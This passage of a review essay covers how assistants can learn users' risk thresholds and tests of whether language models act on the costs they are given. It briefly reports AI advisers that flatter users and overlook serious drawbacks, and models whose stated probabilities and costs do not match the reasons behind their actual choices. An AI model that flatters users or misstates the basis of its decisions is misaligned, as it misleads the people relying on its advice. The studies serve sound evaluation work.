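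Asking clients about a changed answer worked much better. In a scripted test, a client gave an answer one level away from their previous one. Models that gave advice immediately changed the recommended stock share by an average of 33.5 percentage points. When the adviser first asked about the difference and the client said it was a mistake, the change shrank to 1.9 points. When the client said it was deliberate, the models still adjusted their advice fully. Real clients may be less sure than the scripted ones which answer is right. Only warning the models that such answers are unreliable had a worse side effect, because the models then told clients who wanted no financial risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%.

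### Do scores predict what people do?

The US survey also recorded what households owned. Among 2,859 households, a one-level difference in the answer was associated with a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share of financial assets held in stocks, after Bakshi and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income and wealth. On the 0–10 scale in a 2022 survey, a one-point difference was associated with a difference of only 0.9 percentage points. The difference between the two ends of the scale is therefore about 31 percentage points for the first question and 9 for the second. Self-reports are related to real investments, but the strength of the relationship depends heavily on the question. Some people may also describe themselves in a way that fits the investments they already have.

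Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer self-reports to lottery tasks, partly because of a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues. People's stated willingness to take risks was related to their traffic offences, smoking and choice of occupation, and a smaller experiment linked such answers to choices with real money. By contrast, a 2014 review by Holt and Laury found little evidence that lottery tasks explain the risks people say they take in everyday life. Frey and colleagues similarly found that risky habits had an average correlation of 0.13 with attitudes and 0.03 with tasks. But people reported both their habits and their attitudes, so a tendency to describe oneself as daring could account for some of the 0.13.

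IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* also questions the reputation of games with real money as the best measure. In their favour, *How to reveal people's preferences* identifies a price list that predicted behaviour in investment and auction games relatively well, though those were also games. Mata, Frey and colleagues noted a lack of research on whether risk attitudes predict later outcomes in people's lives, and Bagaïni and colleagues still found few such studies in 2025.

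Hardly any of this evidence concerns the probability at which someone pays for a precaution. The closest test is a road-salt experiment in which Grounds found that students' answers about financial risks did not predict when they salted the roads.

### No single attitude, or noisy tests?

The tests may disagree because people have no single attitude to risk, or because the tests measure it badly. The tests' reliabilities help distinguish these explanations. If two tests measure exactly the same attitude, their correlation should be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.25 for two tasks with reliabilities of 0.25 each. The average correlation between tasks in Bagaïni and colleagues' data was 0.20, so noise could explain most of the disagreement between tasks.

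Noise alone can't explain the disagreement between tasks and self-reported attitudes. If both measured the same trait and differed only by noise, their expected correlation would be √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39, but the actual average was about 0.1 or less. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over many different tests, but Frey and colleagues corrected each correlation for measurement error separately and still found a clear gap. The tasks in their study also had an average correlation of only 0.08 with each other, which is lower than noise alone would predict given their average retest correlation of 0.46.

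Some tasks may measure other things besides risk attitude. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better number skills and working memory described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. They found no such relationship in tasks on average, but the results varied widely, partly because the tasks presented choices differently.

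*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower disagreement, between the choices people make and the values they name. Someone might choose $14 over a coin flip for $30 or nothing, but then say that the flip is worth $16 to them. In most earlier experiments, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when naming a value. This difference can appear even if their preferences never change, provided that naming a value is harder than choosing. For example, a person who slightly prefers the $14 might choose it on 90% of occasions but value the flip at less than $14 on only 60%.

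After allowing for such differences in noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of 747 experiments were compatible with stable preferences. But when they compared each person's choices with their valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets. This second test is more sensitive, but it assumes that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, which may be wrong.

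In Holzmeister and Stefan's study, students rated their choices as riskier in the tasks where they had taken more risk. Holzmeister and Stefan argue from this that people deliberately take different amounts of risk in different tasks. This is modest evidence, since a person can recognise that a choice was risky without having had a good reason to make it.

People do seem to have a stable general attitude to risk. Frey and colleagues extracted a common factor from their measures, and its retest correlation was 0.85. But it accounted for only about a fifth of the differences between people's results overall, and for almost none of the differences in their task results. This suggests that people's attitudes to risk also vary greatly between situations, and that lottery tasks measure them very noisily.

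### A general score or a question about the tent?

An assistant should ask about the tent instead of relying on a general score if people's attitudes differ between decisions, but if the problem is noise, a single question about the tent will be unreliable too. Suppose its reliability is 0.5, similar to that of the survey questions Bakshi and colleagues examined. The answer would then correlate at √0.5, or 0.71, with the host's real threshold. A general score as reliable as Frey and colleagues' common factor would do better only if the general attitude correlated with that threshold above 0.77. If the assistant asked two equally reliable questions about the tent, that correlation would need to be above 0.89. Self-reports and tasks correlate far more weakly than this, and measuring the common factor took a day of testing.

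Clatterbuck and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with the general 0–10 question and sorting users into five broad classes. They prefer broad classes because a precise score based on noisy answers mostly reflects the noise. In their example, an assistant advises people who answer 0 or 1 to arrive six hours before an international flight, people who answer 4 to 6 three hours before, and people who answer 9 or 10 one hour before. The assistant then adjusts its travel advice using feedback and observed choices, but doesn't apply those adjustments to other areas such as investments.

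Broad classes make sense as a first guess, since small errors in a threshold do little harm. But no one has tested these classes, and they ignore how much a user stands to lose. A traveller who can easily catch the next flight can reasonably get to the airport later than one who would miss a wedding, even if both rate their risk tolerance as 5.

For the host with $3,000, the stakes also affect the threshold more than the score does. Going from four safe choices to eight on the price list lowers the threshold from about 15% to about 9%, whereas halving the possible damage to $1,000 raises it to nearly 30%. An assistant with time for only two questions should therefore ask first about the costs and losses, then about the lowest chance of a storm at which the host would hire the tent.

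## Learning a threshold from answers, choices and conversation

If an assistant asks a host for the lowest chance of a storm at which they would hire a tent, the answer may be little more than a guess, because few people have thought about it. Most people find it easier to say whether they would hire one at a given chance. The assistant can estimate the threshold from several of these yes-or-no answers, or from what the host did on earlier occasions, as long as it allows for mistakes.

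### Updating on a yes or a no

Suppose an assistant knows nothing about a new user and treats every threshold between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Today's forecast is a 30% chance of a storm, so the assistant asks whether the user would hire a tent at 30%. It assumes that people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. The user says yes, which could have happened in two ways:

- The threshold is below 30% and the answer is correct. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
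- The threshold is above 30% and the answer is a mistake. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the threshold is below 30% is now 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

A standard rule is to ask the question that splits the assistant's belief in half. The 79% is spread evenly between 0 and 30%, so half of the total belief lies below 30% × 0.50/0.79, or about 19%. The assistant should next ask whether the user would hire a tent at 19%. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this rule to Horstein, who wanted to send a number over an unreliable channel. It also cites a proof that the rule is the best one for reducing entropy, a measure of the assistant's uncertainty.

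When a question splits the belief in half, the method in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) implies that an answer with 90% reliability multiplies the belief on the side it supports by 1.8 and on the other side by 0.2. A second yes would therefore raise the probability that the threshold is below 19% from 50% to 90%.

### When to stop asking

The assistant should stop asking questions when another answer would reduce expected regret by too little to justify the user's effort. Regret from a wrong threshold grows with the square of the error, so the best threshold to use is the average of the remaining possible thresholds, weighted by their probabilities. The expected regret per forecast is then half the loss multiplied by the variance of those thresholds.

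This table is for a user whose real threshold is 15% and who would lose $2,000 in a storm. Forecasts are again assumed to be spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Latest answer | Threshold to use | Expected regret per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | $83 |
| Yes at 30% | 25% | $55 |
| Yes at 19% | 13% | $17 |
| No at 10% | 19% | $23 |

The first two answers reduce expected regret by $66. The third answer raises it, because a no at 10% makes high thresholds more plausible again. A yes would have reduced it to $5, so the third question saves about $3.50 on average. Even the best third question, at about 15%, would save less than $4 per forecast. Another question may not be worth answering for someone planning one party, but someone planning ten could save nearly $40.

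A question that splits the belief in half sometimes reduces regret less than another question would. After the first yes, there is still a 21% chance that the answer was a mistake and the real threshold is above 30%, perhaps far above. Asking about 34% would in effect double-check that answer, and would save an average of $22 per forecast, compared with $16 for asking about 19%. But double-checking helps only if the user doesn't repeat the same mistake.

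The assumption of 90% accuracy is also too simple. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) calls constant accuracy "problematic", because answers may be less reliable near the threshold. Someone with a threshold of 15% will rarely hesitate at 80% but may answer either way at 16%. Repeated halving moves the questions towards the threshold, where answers are least reliable, so later questions are probably worth even less than the table suggests.

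### Asking only what could change the advice

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied a similar stopping rule to prenatal testing. The tests detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but increase the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a patient feels about each outcome. Many clinics recommended testing to every woman over 35, but Chajewska and colleagues thought this policy rarely suited all of them.

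Their program starts from the values that earlier patients gave, instead of treating all values as equally likely. At each step it asks the standard-gamble question with the highest value of information, which is the average amount by which the answer would improve the decision. It stops when the expected regret falls below a limit.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the recorded values of 51 pregnant women. With a loose limit it needed an average of two to four questions, depending on the mother's age, and with a strict limit six to nine, which is few for a problem with 108 possible outcomes. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the average loss was at most 0.04 with the loose limit and 0.015 with the strict one. But the largest loss with the loose limit was 0.28, so asking only a few questions served some patients badly. Most questions were far from the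 patient's point of indifference, which should make them easier to answer. The answers came from the recorded values, so the test did not show how the program copes with mistaken answers.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) added mistaken answers and a penalty for each question. Boutilier also pointed out that a program that looks only one question ahead can stop too early. For example, suppose the forecast gives a 20% chance of a storm and a tent costs $300. A storm would cost the host $4,000, but only if the host is renting sound equipment and has no insurance. The assistant assigns each of these two conditions a 30% chance, independently of the other.

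The average loss without a tent is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × $4,000, or $72, so the assistant would advise against one. If it learned only that the host was renting equipment, or only that the host had no insurance, the average loss would be $240, still less than the price of the tent. Neither question seems worth asking by itself. But 9% of hosts face both problems and would save an average of $500 each by hiring a tent, so asking both questions is worth an average of $45 per host.

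### When the assistant knows only a range

If an assistant has no basis for judging some thresholds more likely than others, it can record only the range that contains the threshold. It can then choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret.

Suppose the forecast is 20% and the assistant knows only that the user's threshold is between 10% and 40%. The right advice depends on why the threshold is uncertain.

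| What the assistant knows | Worst regret if the user hires | Worst regret if the user goes without | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm would cost $2,000, and the tent, including the trouble of putting it up, costs $200 to $800 | $400 | $200 | Go without |
| The tent costs $300, and a storm would cost $750 to $3,000 | $150 | $300 | Hire |

In the top row, going without costs $400 on average. Hiring could cost as much as $800, which is $400 more than going without, while going without costs at most $200 more than hiring. In the bottom row, hiring the tent costs at most $150 more than going without, but going without could cost $300 more than hiring. To apply the rule, the assistant therefore needs to know the size of the stakes as well as the range of thresholds.

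Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, used yes/no questions to narrow such ranges. They first chose each question by how much its least helpful answer would help, but this got stuck after at most five questions because every remaining question had at least one answer that would not have helped. Choosing by expected improvement worked much better. In 40 simulated auctions for three goods, the regret the program could guarantee fell below 10% within 20 questions, while the actual regret fell below 10% within five. An assistant that keeps asking until it can guarantee low regret may therefore ask many more questions than it needs.

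The method assumes that every answer is correct. If a user with a threshold of 35% mistakenly says yes at 30%, the program permanently rules out the real threshold. The Bayesian assistant would still give some probability to thresholds above 30%, so later answers could correct the mistake.

### Learning from past choices

An assistant can learn without asking anything if it knows what the user did on earlier days. It can do this with a logit choice model, in which people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equally good. If D is the average amount the person would save by taking the precaution, then

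probability of acting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D/T))

where T sets how noisy the person's choices are. For the host, D is 2,000p − 300 dollars, where p is the forecast probability. If T is $100, the host hires a tent 12% of the time at a forecast of 5%, 50% of the time at 15%, 73% at 20% and 95% at 30%.

Suppose a user would lose $2,000 in a storm, and the assistant assigns equal probability to the user's threshold being 15% or 30%. It has a record of what the user did on three days.

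| Forecast | Choice | Probability of the choice if the threshold is 15% | Probability of the choice if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Hired a tent | 98% | 73% |
| 10% | Went without | 73% | 98% |
| 20% | Hired a tent | 73% | 12% |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.52 for a threshold of 15% and 0.09 for 30%, so the assistant should now be 86% confident in 15%. The choices at 35% and 10% cancel out, so all of the evidence comes from the day with a 20% forecast. A long record of choices may therefore reveal little if the forecast was rarely close to the user's threshold. If the user's choices were noisier, with T at $300, the same three days would justify only 63% confidence.

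### The same choice with different beliefs

The calculation also assumes that the user believed the forecast. Suppose Ana and Ben each hire a $300 tent on a cloudy day. Ana thinks the chance of a storm is 10% and would lose $4,000 if one hit and she had no tent. Ben thinks the chance is 40% and would lose $1,000. Without a tent, each expects to lose $400 on average, so they would make the same choice that day whatever a tent cost.

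Ana's threshold is 7.5% and Ben's is 30%, so if a calibrated forecast later gives a 20% chance of a storm, Ana should hire a tent and Ben should not. An assistant that assumed they had both believed a 20% forecast on the cloudy day might conclude that each would lose $2,000 in a storm and has a threshold of 15%. At the later 20% forecast, it would tell Ben to hire a tent, wasting $100 on average. At a 10% forecast, it would wrongly tell Ana to go without. Copying a user's past choices, one of the approaches that Clatterbuck and colleagues consider, would also copy any mistaken beliefs behind those choices.

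Economists have studied this problem in general terms. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) uses the example of a woman buying insurance. Several combinations of beliefs and values predict her insurance choices equally well, but predicting whether she will book a holiday requires knowing her actual beliefs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) concludes that ordinary choices cannot reveal someone's beliefs without the added assumption that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which event occurs. That assumption is doubtful for a host who would find a $300 bill more painful after a ruined party.

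Computer scientists have tried to infer beliefs and preferences together. The model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) allows for false beliefs and giving in to temptation. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that an agent can infer a person's goals regardless of the person's beliefs, but only if the person chooses in a particular way. For the tent, it would be simpler to ask "How likely did you think a storm was?" An assistant can also save the forecast the user saw, though some users will have adjusted it in their heads.

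### Questions written by language models

People seldom describe their preferences as probabilities, so a language model can help by interpreting ordinary remarks. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents an investment adviser that combines a language model with Bayesian updating. The system keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much a client cares about matters such as risk. When the client compares two portfolios, it updates the weights with a logit model. When the client writes a remark such as "I love volatility", the language model converts it into evidence of a higher risk tolerance.

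Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors, played by another language model, with 75 portfolios to choose from. Its average regret fell from 0.278 after one question to 0.038 after five, over 90% lower than that of two earlier systems at the same stage. Regret sometimes rose again with more questions, and for two of the investors a version that asked only for comparisons did better in the end. The invented investors judged portfolios by a weighted sum of their features, as GUIDE assumes clients do, so real clients may be harder to learn about.

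GUIDE's early advantage came partly from starting with survey data on real investors. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, also found that data on other users made a large difference. Their system learns which preferences tend to go together, so it can use one answer to predict the answers to questions it hasn't asked. Its responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed far fewer questions. These preferences were about how to explain things, such as how much detail to give. The method may not work as well for risk attitudes, because the correlations between them in different areas may be too weak.

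A language model can also estimate whether a question is worth asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what a user might want, imagine possible answers to a question, and ask it only if the expected improvement outweighed an assumed burden on the user. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The tests included guessing an animal and diagnosing a disease, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess of the animal. Methods that ask until the model is confident enough ignore such differences in stakes. The burden of a question may also depend on its timing, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research on how badly timed interruptions affect people's work.

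Without such a method, models choose questions poorly. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) says models tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little. Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences produced responses that fit the user worse than generic ones.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether models ask about facts that matter. They gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as assigning drivers to routes, and withheld some facts. They used minimax regret to measure how much each missing fact mattered. For example, one vehicle's early return time might change the best plan, while a similar limit on another vehicle might not. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that did not. The models'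 first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

Tang and colleagues also compared 19 people with a simulated user. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's. The good results of GUIDE and similar systems with simulated users may therefore overstate how much an assistant would learn from real users.

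Some users also have no settled preference to report. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help such people form preferences, for instance by showing examples. An assistant could explain to the host that hiring a tent whenever the forecast chance of a storm is 20% means paying for about four unused tents for each one that is needed. The host could then decide whether that seems reasonable.

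### Using remembered preferences

An assistant can store the threshold it has learned for someone, but the person's preferences may change or the record may be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies how an agent can distinguish a real change in preferences from a corrupted memory, and when it should ask the user. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, a question has a loss of κ, and the answer is wrong with probability ε. Always asking then has an average loss of κ + ε. If the loss from a question is 5% of the loss from a wrong decision and 10% of answers are wrong, asking is better whenever decisions from memory would be wrong more than 15% of the time. The paper does not measure how accurate people's answers are.

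Since a threshold from one party may not suit another, the assistant should also store the costs and losses behind it.

### A study of conversational financial advisers

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested conversational advice on people instead of simulated users. They recruited 64 people at a university and kept data from 60. Each participant read a short description of an investor, then played that investor in a conversation with an adviser based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The three investors were a growth-oriented healthcare enthusiast, a conservative income seeker and a risk-taker who looked for undervalued companies.

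The adviser first asked about the participant's investment preferences, which typically took about five minutes. It then discussed four stocks, and the participant ranked them. Takayanagi and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores. Each participant tried two versions of the adviser, which differed either in whether they had the information from the first conversation or in whether their personality was extroverted or conscientious.

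The table shows the share of each investor's preferences that the advisers identified. A random guess would get 50%.

| Investor | Human expert | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented | 78% | 78% |
| Conservative | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

The human figures come from only nine conversations, but the gap for the risk-taking investor is large. Some participants confused financial terms, such as growth stocks and value stocks. The model sometimes recorded preferences that participants had not expressed, especially when they were unsure or contradicted themselves.

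The correlation between participants' rankings and the expert's was 0.11 when the adviser had no personal information and 0.31 when it did. The correlation was 0.48 when the adviser had identified more than half of the preferences correctly and −0.23 when it had not. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser with wrong information steers people towards unsuitable stocks. That is plausible, but a participant's misunderstanding of the investor's description could have caused both the failed conversation and the poor ranking. Giving wrong profiles to randomly chosen advisers would separate these explanations.

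Participants rated the advisers with and without personal information similarly on most questions, including trust. The extroverted adviser led to worse rankings than the conscientious one (correlations of 0.12 and 0.26), but participants were more willing to use it again (5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.9). They were also more satisfied with it overall (5.6 compared with 5.3), though that difference was not statistically significant. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks. With only 31 people in this comparison and no reported test of the difference in ranking quality, the evidence that people prefer a worse adviser is suggestive at best.

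Still, the ratings are a reason to be cautious about systems that learn from them. *PreFER* (2026) proposes an automated investment adviser that makes a recommendation, asks the client to score it and uses the score to update its estimate of the client's risk aversion. It accepts a recommendation once the score is high enough, without knowing the client's exact risk aversion. This reduces the number of questions in the same way as Chajewska and colleagues' stopping rule, but a client's score doesn't directly measure regret. If clients give higher scores to a cheerful adviser, the system could stop at a recommendation they like but that doesn't suit them.

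## Controlled tests: do language models act on the costs they are given?

An assistant that has learned what a tent costs and what a storm would do still has to use those figures when it gives advice. Researchers can test this by giving a language model a decision with stated costs and comparing its choice with the one those costs justify. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues found that several models made no mistakes on simple problems. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that all four models they tested had trouble adopting the costs in their instructions.

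### Splitting a model's regret

Sun and colleagues compare three actions: the best one, the one the model chooses, and the one that follows from the costs and the model's own stated probability. This splits the model's regret into two parts:

belief loss = expected loss of the action its stated probability implies − expected loss of the best action

optimisation residual = expected loss of the action it chooses − expected loss of the action its stated probability implies

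Both lines use the true probability to work out expected losses, and the two parts add up to the total regret.

Suppose the true chance of a storm is 25%. Hiring the tent costs the host $300 and going without it costs $500 on average, so the host should hire it. Hiring is worthwhile only if the chance of a storm is above 15%, so an assistant that states a 10% chance should advise going without the tent to be consistent with that figure.

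| Stated chance | Advice | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Hire | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | Go without | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| 25% | Go without | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| 10% | Hire | $200 | −$200 | $0 |

The residual in the bottom row is negative because the advice is better than following the stated probability would be. This can happen by luck, or because the model's choice reflected something that its stated probability left out.

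Belief loss is also the regret that would remain if the model only stated a probability and a calculator used that probability to choose the action. If a model's total regret is higher than its belief loss, the calculator would have chosen better than the model.

Sun and colleagues divide each regret by the largest regret possible in that decision so they can average across decisions with different stakes. The host's largest possible regret is $1,700, so a regret of $200 becomes 0.12.

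### A test with nine thresholds

In the main test, a model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, followed by one new case. It estimates the probability that the new case will have a positive outcome. In separate conversations, it decides whether to label the case positive under nine pairs of costs, which give thresholds from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. The instructions are to choose the label with the lower expected cost. The true probabilities range from 2% to 98%.

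When they could reason, meaning write out intermediate steps before answering, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no regret at any threshold on tables with one feature or none. Tables with five features were harder. The results table shows a selection of the results, and its parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
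|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | None | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

For comparison, applying a 50% threshold to the true probabilities, whatever the costs, would give a total regret of about 0.04, and tossing a coin would give about 0.22. So the models at the top of the table were clearly using the costs, while Qwen would have done better to ignore them and apply a 50% threshold to its stated probabilities.

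The models with reasoning handled the costs almost perfectly. Their regret came mainly from their beliefs about how likely the outcome was, and some of these beliefs were defensible. In the test, the outcome depends only on how many features a case has, which the instructions don't mention. If the new case has three of the five features, 50 rows of the table also have three and are relevant, but only about five of them have the same three. Sun and colleagues recalculated the regret as if the frequency among exact matches were the right answer. It fell from 0.021 to almost zero for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, and from 0.022 to about 0.003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. These models probably relied on the few exact matches because they hadn't detected that only the number of features matters.

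GPT-5.5 without reasoning had a different problem. Sun and colleagues checked how often its choice was the one that its own stated probability implied.

| What GPT-5.5 could see when choosing | Agreement without reasoning | Agreement with medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence only | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| The evidence and its stated probability | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Its stated probability only | 87.7% | 100% |

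When shown the probability, the model only had to compare two expected costs, but without reasoning it still got 10% to 12% of these comparisons wrong. If the probabilities were evenly spread, always using a 50% threshold would have matched the correct choice about 78% of the time, so the model was roughly halfway between ignoring the costs and applying them correctly. Sun and colleagues point out that the model may not have based its choices entirely on the probability it was shown. But with reasoning on, the same model made almost no such errors.

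Some models also gave inconsistent answers across thresholds. As the threshold rises, a consistent model should switch only once, from acting to not acting. An inconsistent one might tell a host that a tent is worth hiring at $600 but not at $400. GPT-5.5 was always consistent with medium reasoning, but without reasoning it was consistent in only 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features. Qwen 3.6 was consistent in 45% to 71%.

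### Training on probabilities, decisions or both

Sun and colleagues next asked whether training could fix either part of the regret. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from a score for each, on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They compared four training schemes:

- **Belief-only training** rewards an accurate probability. The reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities.
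- **Decision-only training** rewards choosing the best action under the stated costs.
- **Separate training** uses half of the examples for each of these goals.
- **Sequential training** has the model state a probability and then choose an action in the same conversation. It rewards an accurate probability and an action that fits it.

The model was trained on three tasks: one using tables with five features, one about hail warnings and one using clinical notes. In the hail task, the model reads a description of the weather around Denver and decides whether to issue a warning. The true probabilities for this task come from HailFinder, a statistical model designed by forecasting experts. In the clinical task, the model reads AI-written notes about simulated patients, some of whom have pneumonia or a cold, and decides whether to order further assessment.

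The next table shows how much each scheme changed total regret. In each cell, the first figure is for choices made in a separate conversation and the second is for choices made with the model's stated probability in view.

| Training | Tables | Hail | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-only | −0.031 / −0.046 | −0.024 / −0.111 | −0.025 / −0.037 |
| Decision-only | −0.015 / −0.010 | −0.184 / −0.032 | −0.180 / −0.073 |
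| Separate | −0.042 / −0.042 | −0.159 / −0.123 | −0.153 / −0.089 |
| Sequential | −0.041 / −0.046 | −0.008 / −0.122 | −0.042 / −0.114 |

The two figures in a cell have different starting points. Even before training, the model's regret was lower with its stated probability in view, so there was less room for improvement in that format.

Better probabilities did not automatically lead to better decisions. Belief-only training reduced belief loss on the hail task by 0.125, but total regret fell by only 0.024 when the model chose in a separate conversation. When the model could see its probability while choosing, most of the improvement in beliefs also showed up in its decisions. Sequential training also worked well when the model could see its probability, but barely improved hail decisions when it couldn't.

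Decision-only training had the opposite effect. It produced the largest fall in regret on separate hail decisions, but belief loss fell by only 0.020, and the model's choices matched its stated probabilities 12 percentage points less often than before. An assistant trained this way might give a user good advice with a probability that doesn't support it, and the user would have no way to check the advice.

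If a calculator makes the final choice, only belief loss matters. On the hail task, all three schemes that reward accurate probabilities reduced belief loss by 0.125 to 0.136, so the simplest would work nearly as well as the others.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the gains extended to new decisions. They trained the model on tables with thresholds of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then tested it on 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For the three schemes that reward accurate probabilities, regret fell about as much at the new thresholds as at the old ones. Decision-only training brought no clear gain at either set, so this test provides little evidence about whether its benefits transfer. But when they added a third option to the clinical task, deferring the decision, decision-only training still reduced regret by 0.123 and separate training by 0.120, without further training on the new option.

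They repeated the training on Llama 3.1 8B and describe the results as consistent overall. Hail was an exception. When the stated probability was shown, Llama's total regret rose by 0.042 after belief-only training and by 0.034 after sequential training. Only separate training clearly reduced regret for both models on every task and in both formats, which makes it the safest choice of the four. However, the improvement on hail means only that the models came closer to HailFinder's probabilities, so their forecasts of real hail may be no better.

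### Recovering costs from a model's choices

Yamin and colleagues inferred the costs that would best explain a model's choices, then checked whether those costs changed when the instructions stated new ones. The models assessed short written descriptions of patients with possible heart disease, diabetes, fever or infant colic. For each patient, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient had the condition.

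Suppose a model rules out a condition when its stated probability is below 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50% and defers in between. The switch at 50% implies that diagnosing and deferring have the same expected cost there. Diagnosing is wrong half the time at that point, so deferring must cost half as much as a false positive. At 12.5%, ruling out the condition must have the same expected cost as deferring. Ruling it out is wrong one time in eight, so a false negative must cost eight times as much as deferring, or four times as much as a false positive. We can infer only these ratios from the model's choices, because doubling all the costs would lead to the same decisions.

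Because real models don't switch so neatly, Yamin and colleagues fitted a logit model, the same kind that can estimate a host's threshold from past choices.

The method relies on the probabilities a model states, but the model may base its choices on different ones. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same tasks and models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a model gives two patients each a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than others with the same stated probability, its choices reflect information that the stated probability left out.

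All 16 combinations of model and task showed some sign that the model's stated probability left out information that affected its choice. Knowing the choice as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so the stated probability left out only a little for the stronger models. The cost estimates changed by no more than 2.5% when the researchers added random errors of about 10% to the probabilities. Systematic errors could matter more. For example, if a model always stated half the probability that it acted on, the method would overestimate the weight the model gives to missed illnesses.

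### What models say about their own costs

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models for the costs directly, once for each condition in general and once for individual patients. They then calculated how often these costs, combined with the model's stated probability, predicted its decision.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
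| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

Some of the costs the models stated predicted their decisions less accurately than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three possible actions. For diabetes, the costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning predicted none of its decisions correctly. All the models rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

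The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit those same decisions. A bigger problem is that the paper describes the models' answers as reports of their own costs, but the prompt asked what the relative costs "should be". A person might sincerely say that missing a heart condition is ten times as bad as a false alarm and still not act that way. The results therefore show a gap between the values models endorse and the ones they act on, and are only indirect evidence that models fail to describe their own behaviour.

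The size of such gaps also depends on the method. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between models' stated preferences and their choices varied greatly with how the researchers asked. It fell to around zero or below when models could decline to choose, which they often did. The option to defer may have had a similar effect on the diagnoses, since some models deferred for almost every patient. Either way, a user who wants to know what threshold an assistant is using is better off giving it some test decisions than relying on its description.

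### Telling a model which costs to use

Yamin and colleagues then stated the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral in the instructions, and inferred the costs again from the new decisions. They measured how far the inferred costs moved towards the stated ones, using a logarithmic scale so that doubling a ratio always counts as the same distance.

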